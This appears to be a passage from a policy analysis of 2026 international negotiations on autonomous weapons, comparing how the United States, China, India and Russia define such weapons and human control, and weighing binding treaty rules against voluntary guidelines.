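| India, inferred from its amendments | Probably inside, because it performs all three functions | Outside | Outside | The Geneva elements for the munition, if an instrument adopts them |
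| Geneva text | Inside | Outside, because the pilot chose the target | Outside | The Geneva elements for the munition, if an instrument adopts them |

The munition is the only system that is clearly classified differently under the definitions, and its classification can change from one mission to the next. If the operator has located a radar and expects no other in the area, the Geneva exclusion could apply because a person has determined the specific target. The American directive treats some homing missiles as semi-autonomous on similar grounds, when tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only the selected target. But a weapon that also has an autonomous mode still needs senior approval, so American officials would review the munition even if most crews planned to use it against radars they had already found.

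The drone's classification is more stable, though it depends on what the drone does if it loses sight of the vehicle. If it breaks off the attack, only the pilot has chosen a target. If it searches for another vehicle and strikes that one, it has selected a target by itself and would count as autonomous under the American and Geneva wording.

### Can a state support a ban that affects nothing it builds?

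Breaking Defense, an American news site, reported in November 2023 that China defined autonomous weapons as only those that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off. The site argued that this let China claim to support a ban while excluding the vast majority of autonomous systems any military might want. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots told the site that China had abstained on that year's UN resolution partly because it disagreed with passages on characteristics and definitions.

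The charge is largely right about the five criteria. They exclude all three systems in the table, even the radar-hunting munition, which chooses its own target. They also cover only weapons with indiscriminate effects, and international humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A ban limited to weapons that meet all five criteria would therefore add very little to existing law, and China could probably sign it without giving up any militarily useful weapon.

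China's conditions for acceptable systems could have more effect. A binding rule that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time would restrict any munition that loses contact after launch. China's requirement of constant human control would do the same if governments read it strictly enough. But the conditions restrict nothing if they only describe weapons that China considers harmless, so the value of China's position depends on whether it would accept them as legal duties.

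The charge is also weaker against the August 2026 proposal. It would cover a drone built to find and kill soldiers without further human action, even if the drone chose its targets carefully and an operator could switch it off. A government could still avoid the rule by describing the drone as an anti-vehicle weapon, which is the problem In den Bosch's example of the 88-millimetre gun illustrates.

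Russia's definition is open to much the same criticism, because it excludes ordnance and any system that involves an operator. The American definition is broad, but a broad definition constrains a government little when the attached rules permit most weapons after a review. According to the United Nations transcript, France said on the morning of 31 August that the characterisation identifies the systems an instrument would cover, not which of them it would prohibit or restrict. A state might accept a broad definition with light rules, or demand a narrow one because it expects a ban.

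France also said that leaving a system out creates no legal void, because international humanitarian law still governs its use. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a government that supports a ban claims to support more than the law it already has to follow.

### Can governments make rules without settling the definition?

One reply is to define the weapons by what they do rather than by their design or technology. The Geneva text does this with its three functions. Bulgaria said this approach would stay relevant as technology changed. A definition by function also avoids a weakness of the five criteria, which treat faults such as indiscriminate effects as part of the definition, so that a weapon without the fault falls outside the rules.

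A definition that requires a weapon to work well can exclude unreliable weapons. South Africa proposed describing systems that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to make identification more certain. But a weapon that often confused buses with tanks might fail that test and so fall outside the text. Demands for accuracy fit better in the rules than in the definition. A purely functional definition does include some weapons that armed forces have used for years, which is why Turkey, India and others fought over the exclusions. Including a weapon in the definition does not ban it, but governments have little reason to rely on that before they know what the rules will be.

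Another reply is to begin negotiations with a working characterisation and improve it later. Ireland called the search for a watertight version before negotiations "futile", and Mexico said negotiators could add any further clarification. The draft allowed governments to revisit the characterisation as technology changed. The expert group reached a result in September with this approach, but it postpones the disagreement. Turkey said it could discuss refinements only if the exclusion for targets chosen by people was kept "in full", and under the consensus rule any party can make the same demand of a treaty.

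Governments could also regulate how forces use weapons without listing the weapons. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and said the substance mattered more than the exact term. Other rules could limit the area a weapon searches, how long it operates and the types of target it may attack. Singapore noted that the draft already covered these subjects in its section on measures, and India wanted to keep questions about the timing of attacks there too.

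If such limits applied to every weapon that searches for its own target, governments would have to decide how large an area a radar-hunting munition may search, for how long, and what its operator must know before launching it, but not whether it was lethal, fully autonomous or ordnance. Questions about search area, duration and operator knowledge are more practical than the argument over definitions, but the answers would restrict weapons that the four powers want to keep. A ban on systems without meaningful human control would also require agreement on how much control is enough.

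## Does a policy of human control commit a state to an accord?

In 2019 the United States, China, India and Russia joined the other CCW parties in endorsing eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One principle is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because a machine cannot be held to account. It does not specify what a person has to do before or during an attack, and the four governments have addressed that question in different kinds of document. An internal directive binds a government's own officers until the government changes it, and a statement to other diplomats binds nobody. A protocol would bind the state itself, which could no longer change the rule alone.

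### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States explained that the word is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

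The directive sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. It does not require a human in the loop for any of these weapons, or a human on the loop for all of them. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but not for someone to watch each attack. With an unsupervised weapon, most of the human judgment may come before launch.

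The directive relies instead on design rules and reviews. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Testers must try it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers must review its legality, and operators need training and controls they can readily understand.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need. The requirement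 of human judgment still applies, but the waiver removes the main check on whether a weapon meets it.

Pentagon officials have described the policy as stricter than its text. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that another told Bloomberg the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements may accurately describe how American forces operate today, but the directive sets neither limit, and the Pentagon could follow it in full while fielding weapons that choose their own targets.

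### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year. The deadline for the update was 3 September, the day before the expert group adopted its report in Geneva.

The memorandum does not mention human judgment, so it neither protects the 2023 phrase nor orders its removal. It does require military AI to be controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system with a person on the loop could meet that standard without that person approving any attack.

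No revised directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may still have met its deadline, since it also withheld its new targeting doctrine from the public, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. If a revision exists, its changes are unknown, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to American policy.

The targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April, has a new chapter on the future, according to a Bloomberg review reported by NDTV. The chapter describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and it foresees systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The forecast does not authorise any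 weapon, but it shows that American planners don't treat human approval of each action as a permanent rule.

After the June order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause them. He also asked how the new directive would deal with targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions on force.

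A Senate committee had already drafted such a law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's defence bill would write both the senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. The bill would also require that operators can supervise a system and intervene, and that the system records how it selected targets. That goes further than the directive, which makes supervision optional. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee left more to the Pentagon in its draft, but asked for guidelines on software that recommends targets or plans operations. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would get through Congress.

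Internal policy also depends on the staff who apply it. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive. But the office that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

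### What China, India and Russia have promised

China's clearest promise comes from its diplomats, who have described acceptable weapons as ones that people control and can suspend at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than the American Directive 3000.09, but it is not an order to Chinese officers, and China appears to have published no equivalent directive.

China's practice is hard to check as well. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a paper by student fellows at the University of Pennsylvania for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes Chinese experiments with swarms of drones and ground robots, and a combat vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also cites a Brookings Institution assessment that outsiders cannot say with high confidence whether China has fielded weapons with greater autonomy.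 China has not published rules for such weapons or used them in combat, so other governments have only its word on how its commanders would control them.

Russia has told the expert group that humans should keep control of weapons, but that each state should decide what form the control takes. Almost any practice could therefore count as human control. Russian diplomats also cite a concept for AI-enabled weapons that the Ministry of Defence approved in 2022. A concept guides planning, so it is weaker evidence of a limit on commanders than an approval procedure would be.

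Some of the software that Russia uses in Ukraine does not test its policy of human control, because it speeds up decisions that a person can still make. Grantland and colleagues describe Glaz, which extracts coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates range and firing data for artillery.

In October 2024 India's armed forces launched an internal framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, which concerns the quality of AI more than control over attacks. Its five principles are reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. They do not include human control, although a reliable and transparent system is easier to control. India's diplomats went further in September 2026 by welcoming the Geneva elements, which do require human control and judgment.

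| State | Public internal policy | Diplomatic position on human control | What a binding accord would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09: human judgment, with senior review of some weapons | Accepted "control and judgment" in the September 2026 elements | The Pentagon could no longer rewrite or waive the agreed rules alone |
| China | No known counterpart | Acceptable weapons stay under human control and people can suspend them | Its promise would become a duty for its commanders |
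| India | Framework for evaluating AI, without a separate principle of human control | Called the September elements a strong foundation | An explicit duty of human control |
| Russia | Ministry of Defence concept of 2022 | Humans keep control in a form that each state chooses | Other states would help to decide what counts as control |

### Why "control" and "judgment" are rival phrases

"Human control" is a person's ability to direct, limit or stop a weapon. "Human judgment" concerns the decision to use force, which a commander can complete before launch. A person can have one without the other. For example, an officer who knows the target area well may use judgment in firing a missile that nobody can recall, but has no control after launch. An operator with a stop button and a blank screen has some control but little basis for judgment.

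The United States has preferred the term "judgment" to "control". In its 2018 paper it argued that the key issue is whether a weapon carries out the commander's intention, and that more manual control does not always help it do so. A homing missile, for example, can hit the intended vehicle more often than a shell that a gunner aims by hand. Campaigners and many governments prefer "control", often as "meaningful human control", because judgment before launch is of little use if civilians arrive an hour later and nobody can call the weapon off.

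The Geneva text joins the two words and puts "context-appropriate" in front of them. The qualifier lets the required control vary with the weapon, the target, the place and the length of the mission, so the standard can be stricter near civilians and looser far from them. On a ship in open water, a sailor supervising an anti-missile gun might be enough. A munition that searches a town for several hours might need a much smaller search area, or a person who confirms each target.

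It also leaves the first assessment to the state that uses the weapon. Another government can dispute that assessment afterwards, but the phrase sets no minimum it could cite. The American adjective "appropriate" has the same effect, so the United States could accept the Geneva wording without changing its policy much. Russia could also interpret the wording to fit its own position, by treating its choice of how to exercise control as a judgment about context.

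### Self-guiding drones and the war with Iran

Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. If jamming has cut the radio link, the pilot cannot stop the drone then, even if a civilian steps into view. The pilot has exercised judgment by choosing the target but no longer has control, so whenever the link failed, the drone would not meet China's condition for acceptable weapons.

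Armies have strong reasons to resist such a strict rule. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and terminal guidance lets them strike despite jamming. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the American forces. Wording that all four powers can accept will probably allow these drones.

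The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel raises a different problem, because people there approved targets with the help of AI. NOTUS writes that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The figure shows how much material a headquarters can now send to the people who approve attacks. It does not show how long anyone spent on a target, since many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some strikes weeks earlier.

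Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The strike, in Minab, killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. Neither outlet reports that an AI system chose the school. An officer reviewing a proposed target would not catch such an error by checking it against the same outdated record. A human was presumably in the loop, as the Pentagon uses the phrase, and an accord on autonomous weapons would not have applied.

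### Do people check what the machine proposes?

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students used a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that accurate instruments contradicted.

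The students were not soldiers and nobody's life depended on them, so the percentages do not transfer to a military headquarters. The same mechanism could still operate there. A person who expects the computer to raise the alarm looks less carefully, and the check is weakest in the rare cases when the computer is wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger test that was closer to military decisions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This supports the American emphasis on training, though the participants came from the general public, and a short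 survey cannot reproduce fatigue or pressure from a superior.

Evidence from actual targeting is thinner and relies on testimony. In *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about software that marked suspected militants in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds checking each marked target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers understood that the software was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers were right, checking the person's sex would have missed nearly all the errors.

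These findings weaken the claim that a person's approval is a sufficient safeguard. They do not show that removing the person would be better, since a tired reviewer still catches some mistakes. More useful rules would give reviewers a second source of information, enough time, and a record of how often they reject a proposal. Directive 3000.09 requires training in a system's limits, but neither it nor the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" sets a minimum time or requires an independent check.

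### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

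In its June memorandum, the White House made the principle general by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is a little narrower, because it applies only to repeated conduct.

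The dispute matters for an accord because the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, yet would not accept a supplier's restriction on weapons with no human in the loop. The Pentagon may want to keep the option of fully autonomous weapons, which its directive and targeting doctrine allow. Or it may object to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do, whatever the limit is. In that second case, the dispute is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a treaty, because governments negotiate treaties and can refuse them. Both explanations are consistent with the memorandum, in which the administration promises to protect the constitutional chain of command and to speed up the use of AI.

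### Does a shared policy make an accord cheap or unnecessary?

The case for an accord on these grounds is that the four powers would have to promise little beyond what they have already said. The American directive contains many of the measures that supporters of a treaty want, including legal review, realistic testing and limits on time and area. It also requires new senior approval when changed algorithms or targets take an autonomous weapon outside what officials first approved. The directive is stricter on this point than the September elements, from which negotiators deleted the review of modified weapons. The United States could agree to restore that review with little added burden on its own forces. China could propose a rule based on its own condition that people can suspend a weapon, and ask the others to match it.

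The same facts support the opposite conclusion. A government that considers its own policy adequate gains little by promising it to its rivals, and it risks other states reading "appropriate" more strictly than it does. The United States would be particularly exposed because anyone can compare its conduct with its published directive, whereas China has published nothing similar. American officials could reasonably conclude that an accord would constrain them more than it would constrain China, even if both signed the same text.

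The American voting record is the best test of which argument has prevailed. The United States switched from supporting the General Assembly's resolutions to opposing them in 2025, while the 2023 directive stayed in force unchanged. The directive therefore cannot explain the switch, but the new administration or the resolution's new reference to negotiations could.

The United States has offered its doctrine to other states as a voluntary pledge. In the Political Declaration of 2023, it asked states to build military AI with methods and data that their own personnel can understand and audit. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and all the EU states joined, according to Grantland and colleagues. A common policy on human control was enough to produce a shared declaration among allies, but it did not lead the United States to accept a protocol.

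A state that joined an accord would therefore mainly lose the freedom to change its policy. Trump could order a new directive in 90 days and yearly reviews after that, and a deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent need. A protocol would stop them from changing or waiving the agreed minimum on their own. If the wording were as loose as "context-appropriate", that minimum would be so low that a state might sign and change nothing. A duty to check each machine-made target against a second source, or to keep the means of stopping a weapon after launch, would make a difference in the field, but each of the four powers would have to promise more than its published policy now requires.

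## Why does the United States prefer voluntary guidelines?

American administrations of both parties have resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that the CCW parties spend two years considering a "code of conduct", which received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In March 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument, because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. In November 2026 the Trump administration asked for five more years of talks, with a non-binding text as the agreed goal. But it had already declined in February to endorse a voluntary declaration, so its objections go beyond treaties.

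### The case in official papers

The United States gave its fullest public account in a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general. It mainly argues that international humanitarian law already contains the necessary prohibitions and regulations. That law places duties on states and people, not machines, so the commander who uses a weapon must judge whether an attack is lawful. The submission adds that armed forces have for decades used weapons that select their own targets, such as the Aegis system on warships and Patriot air defences, without legal controversy.

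The submission also warns against rules based on technical criteria, which advances in the field could make obsolete. It compares the software in a weapon to the engine in a rocket. The law regulates how people use the rocket, not whether its engine burns solid or liquid fuel. Another argument is that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and so favour "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk.

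In 2024 the United States still left some room for new law. It wanted the expert group to clarify how existing rules apply and then identify any gaps. By 2026 its position had hardened. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes an American working paper of 4 November. In it, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly than binding ones, and that such rules would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that ratified a treaty and those that did not. It also said nobody had established that autonomous weapons require new prohibitions.

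These papers put less emphasis on the fear of losing ground to rivals. The 2024 submission does not mention a race with China or argue that other states would sign a treaty and cheat. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani paraphrase one of the arguments they say American delegates repeat in Geneva, that fixed standards would weaken American forces against adversaries who face no such limits.

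The competitive argument is more explicit in domestic policy. In a January memo, the Pentagon prioritized faster adoption of AI to achieve "Military AI Dominance", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the memo also tells officials to eliminate bureaucratic barriers to AI. The memo concerns the Pentagon's own procedures, but a government removing its own barriers has a reason to refuse new ones from abroad.

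### The draft articles of 2023

In May 2023 the United States submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles follow the two-tier approach that many states in the expert group supported, which is to ban some weapons and regulate the rest.

Under the first tier, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians or spread terror among them. They also must not design weapons whose attacks would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or whose attacks would not be the responsibility of commanders and operators. These bans would prohibit very little that existing law allows. For example, a weapon that caused excessive harm in one attack out of three would be allowed because it would not do so invariably, although the commander who used it could still break the law.

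For other weapons, a soldier may rely on a machine to choose targets only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether this is lawful can depend on how well the machine is expected to perform, what alternatives the soldier has and how urgent the situation is. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile could therefore rely on automation more readily than a planner with a day to choose a building. The articles also list precautions a commander might consider, such as rescheduling an attack for when fewer civilians are nearby, but do not require any particular one. States should provide training, clear rules of engagement and controls that operators can readily understand.

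The expert group did not adopt the articles. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, notes that the group did not adopt other states' proposals either, and settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions. The articles reappeared in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). They show that the United States was willing to describe some autonomous weapons as prohibited, as long as the prohibition came from existing law.

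### From the Political Declaration to A Coruña

The State Department presented its Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It covers every military use of AI, from logistics to weapons. The first version contained twelve practices and a later one ten. States that endorse it say they should test systems throughout their working lives and build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also say they should publish appropriate information about how they carry out the measures. By May 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, and they had a forum for sharing methods and helping one another with technical problems.

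Campaigners saw the Declaration as a rival to a treaty. The American Society of International Law survey quotes a Stop Killer Robots official calling the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The United States replied in its 2024 submission that the Declaration was separate from the Geneva talks and complemented them. Both views are partly right, because the Declaration covers software that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out, but a government can also cite it when others ask for binding rules.

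The Declaration's standing under the present administration is unclear. In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the United States was stepping back from leadership on the subject. They referred to training and support "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that the REAIM summits could take over some of that work. The commitments may remain formally in place, but a declaration that depends on regular meetings loses most of its practical value if its sponsor stops running them.

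The United States endorsed the outcome texts of the first two REAIM summits, but not the third. A later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) shows 45 endorsers, ten more than at the close of the summit, but still not the United States. Of the six countries that had sponsored the draft articles with the United States, all but Poland are on the list.

An official American reason for the refusal is hard to find. Delegates quoted in Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* said strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a researcher quoted in a Reuters report in ThePrint, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

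The content of the joint declaration does little to explain why the United States refused to sign it. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the principles included human responsibility for weapons, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The United States had asked other countries for much the same in its own Declaration. The joint declaration also created no legal duty, so the argument that a treaty would be too rigid cannot explain the refusal. Politics between Washington and Europe is therefore the more likely explanation, though this is an inference.

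### Is existing law enough?

Both sides agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether a person can still comply with them after letting a machine choose the target. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) argues that machines cannot read the subtle cues that distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or weigh civilian harm against military gain as a situation changes. The United States replies that machines don't have to, because the commander makes those judgments.

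That reply works well for a gun that fires at incoming missiles over the open sea, where the commander knows in advance what it will shoot at. It is weaker for a munition that searches a town for several hours, because the commander must judge the likely harm before anyone knows the target. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, raises a related problem in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, but even a careful commander cannot see whether an enemy is wounded or surrenders after the weapon is launched.

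Existing law could still resolve such cases if states agreed on how it applied to them. A government could say, for example, that no commander can lawfully send a munition of this kind into a town without limiting its search area. The United States has accepted the need for this work and says it is not enough to repeat that the law applies, but its draft articles address such cases only in general terms. Under "due diligence", one government could approve the munition and another could call the same attack unlawful, with no ready legal means of settling the dispute.

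Responsibility after a mistake is also in dispute. The United States says in its submission that a state remains responsible for what its forces do with autonomous weapons, that individuals remain responsible for their own conduct, and that automatic logs could make investigations easier. Human Rights Watch sees large obstacles to holding any individual to account. Both can be right, because a log can show that a weapon mistook a bus for a military truck, but if the operator launched it in good faith after proper training, the log may also show that the operator committed no crime. The state might owe compensation even though no person was guilty. Existing law therefore covers states better than individuals, and a treaty could close part of that gap by specifying who must authorise an attack and what that person must know.

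### Do autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The United States has argued since 2018 that emerging weapons technologies can reduce harm to civilians, first in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a paper for the expert group. In its 2024 submission, it said that software can combine data from several sensors to identify a target more accurately, and can direct a strike at a particular part of a target rather than the whole. It added that an uncrewed system can wait and gather more information, because no soldier dies if the enemy shoots first. It also argued that uncrewed systems can reduce the risk of escalation, because losing a machine puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a crew.

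These mechanisms are plausible, but they describe only what the technology could do. The submission's one comparison of actual performance is that machines hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than human gunners, and it gives no figures for this. It does not compare civilian deaths from autonomous and human-directed attacks in similar conditions. Most of its examples are air defences, whose record is weak evidence about attacks on the ground.

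The evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports a UN finding that drones caused 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan, but it also says that people still control these drones remotely. The figure therefore does not show whether drones that chose their own targets would kill more civilians or fewer. Mako and Al-Thani cite Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza against the American position, but officers approved those targets, so the case does not show how an autonomous weapon would perform.

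A treaty might not forbid the weapons that the United States describes. The ICRC's proposed bans cover unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, so a predictable defence against missiles could stay in use. The hard case for the ICRC is an accurate weapon that attacks soldiers in a town where the alternative is artillery. If the weapon killed fewer civilians than artillery, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. Hinds told Alabama Public Radio that better technology cannot fix the moral problem of letting an algorithm make such decisions. Someone who accepts that argument would keep the ban even if the American prediction proved correct. Someone who cares only about civilian deaths would want trials and data first.

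### Would a treaty go out of date?

A treaty that named particular algorithms would probably become outdated. The September 2026 elements avoid this problem by describing what a weapon does, as the Pentagon's definition has done since 2012. The American warning about technical criteria is therefore a good argument against naming algorithms in a treaty, and the drafters have largely accepted it.

Non-binding rules are easier to change because no parliament has to ratify them, but they can still be slow to write or revise. The Pentagon took more than ten years to update Directive 3000.09, which needed no other country's consent. In Geneva, the United States wanted five years to work on voluntary guidelines, while seven other governments proposed to draft a binding protocol in one year. Ratifying the protocol would have taken more time, but the American plan would hardly have produced rules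 sooner.

Rules that are easy to revise are also easier to weaken. Human Rights Watch says the Pentagon's January memo apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment. It is unclear how the memo affected the directive, since the White House was still ordering an update to the directive in June. If the memo did remove the requirement, other states would have good reason to doubt that a voluntary American promise would last.

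If only some allies ratified a protocol, those fighting together would have to follow different rules. That is a valid objection to separate legal regimes, but a voluntary declaration also divides states into those that endorse it and those that don't. Armed forces can cope with such differences, as they have with landmines. WGCU notes that the United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet over time it stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpile.

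### Would restraint hand China a lead?

A rule that bound only the United States could put it at a disadvantage to China, and American planners have good reason to take that competition seriously. Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes of AI for steering uncrewed combat vehicles and for identifying and striking targets.

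A protocol ratified by both the United States and China would rule out the same options for both. The United States already limits itself through a directive that China has not matched, and a shared rule could narrow that difference. If China might stay outside the protocol, the United States could withhold its own ratification until China joined.

The same rule can affect countries differently. An American force in the western Pacific would operate far from home and might often lose contact with its drones, so a requirement to keep every weapon under a person's control could hamper it more than a Chinese force near its own coast. This is a reason to bargain over the rule, and the rule could also favour the United States on other points.

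Free Press Journal describes governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone hold back, but none wants to hold back alone. A binding rule is a common solution, provided each side can tell whether the others are complying. Compliance is hard to check with software, and this difficulty is the strongest part of the competitive argument. Secretary of State Marco Rubio seemed to express a similar doubt the weekend before the conference, when he warned against "quoting laws to men with swords". WGCU treats the remark as a sign of the administration's general doubts about international law, so it may not have been about these weapons.

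The Geneva text concerns weapons, so it offers little support for the claim that a protocol would slow American AI in general. A company that trains a language model for offices or hospitals would have no new duties under it. Arms makers would have some, but the Pentagon already requires legal reviews and realistic tests. The largest burden would be a strict rule on predictability, which might exclude weapons whose software even its designers find hard to explain.

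### Disagreement at home

Few American critics of the administration's policy are asking for a treaty. A Senate committee wants to put the rules on human judgment and senior review into law, which would make them harder for a president to remove, but the United States would still set them on its own.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, disagrees with the administration mainly about whether to take part in international talks. He and Kahn argue that scaling back the REAIM summits would be a mistake and that middle powers should continue without the United States if necessary. They are less enthusiastic about binding rules. They think the UN negotiations could become disconnected from what armed forces are doing, and that militaries need practical help in using AI safely.

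AI companies disagree about the limits they should set themselves. According to Hiebert, Anthropic meant to keep its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons at least until it could be sure the weapons would not hit civilians or friendly soldiers. Better technology could answer that objection, but not the ICRC's moral one. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" in an agreement with the Pentagon, reached on the day the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Its head of national security said the company would supply its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into weapons. The head of its robotics team resigned in protest a few days later. Elon Musk's xAI also supplies its Grok model to the armed forces.

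The cloud restriction keeps OpenAI's model off a drone that has lost its radio link, but it would not stop a model in a data centre from proposing targets to a headquarters. A contract restriction also binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's agreement within a day. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned of a "race to the bottom" if the government rewards the first company to drop its limits. A law or treaty would avoid that problem by applying to the Pentagon whichever company it used.

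### Which objections could better wording meet?

The dispute over "human control" was about the wording of the draft. Mako and Al-Thani report that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the phrase and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Six months later it accepted "human control and judgment" with the qualifier "context-appropriate". Negotiators can likewise address concerns about technical definitions and the loss of existing air defences through careful drafting and exclusions.

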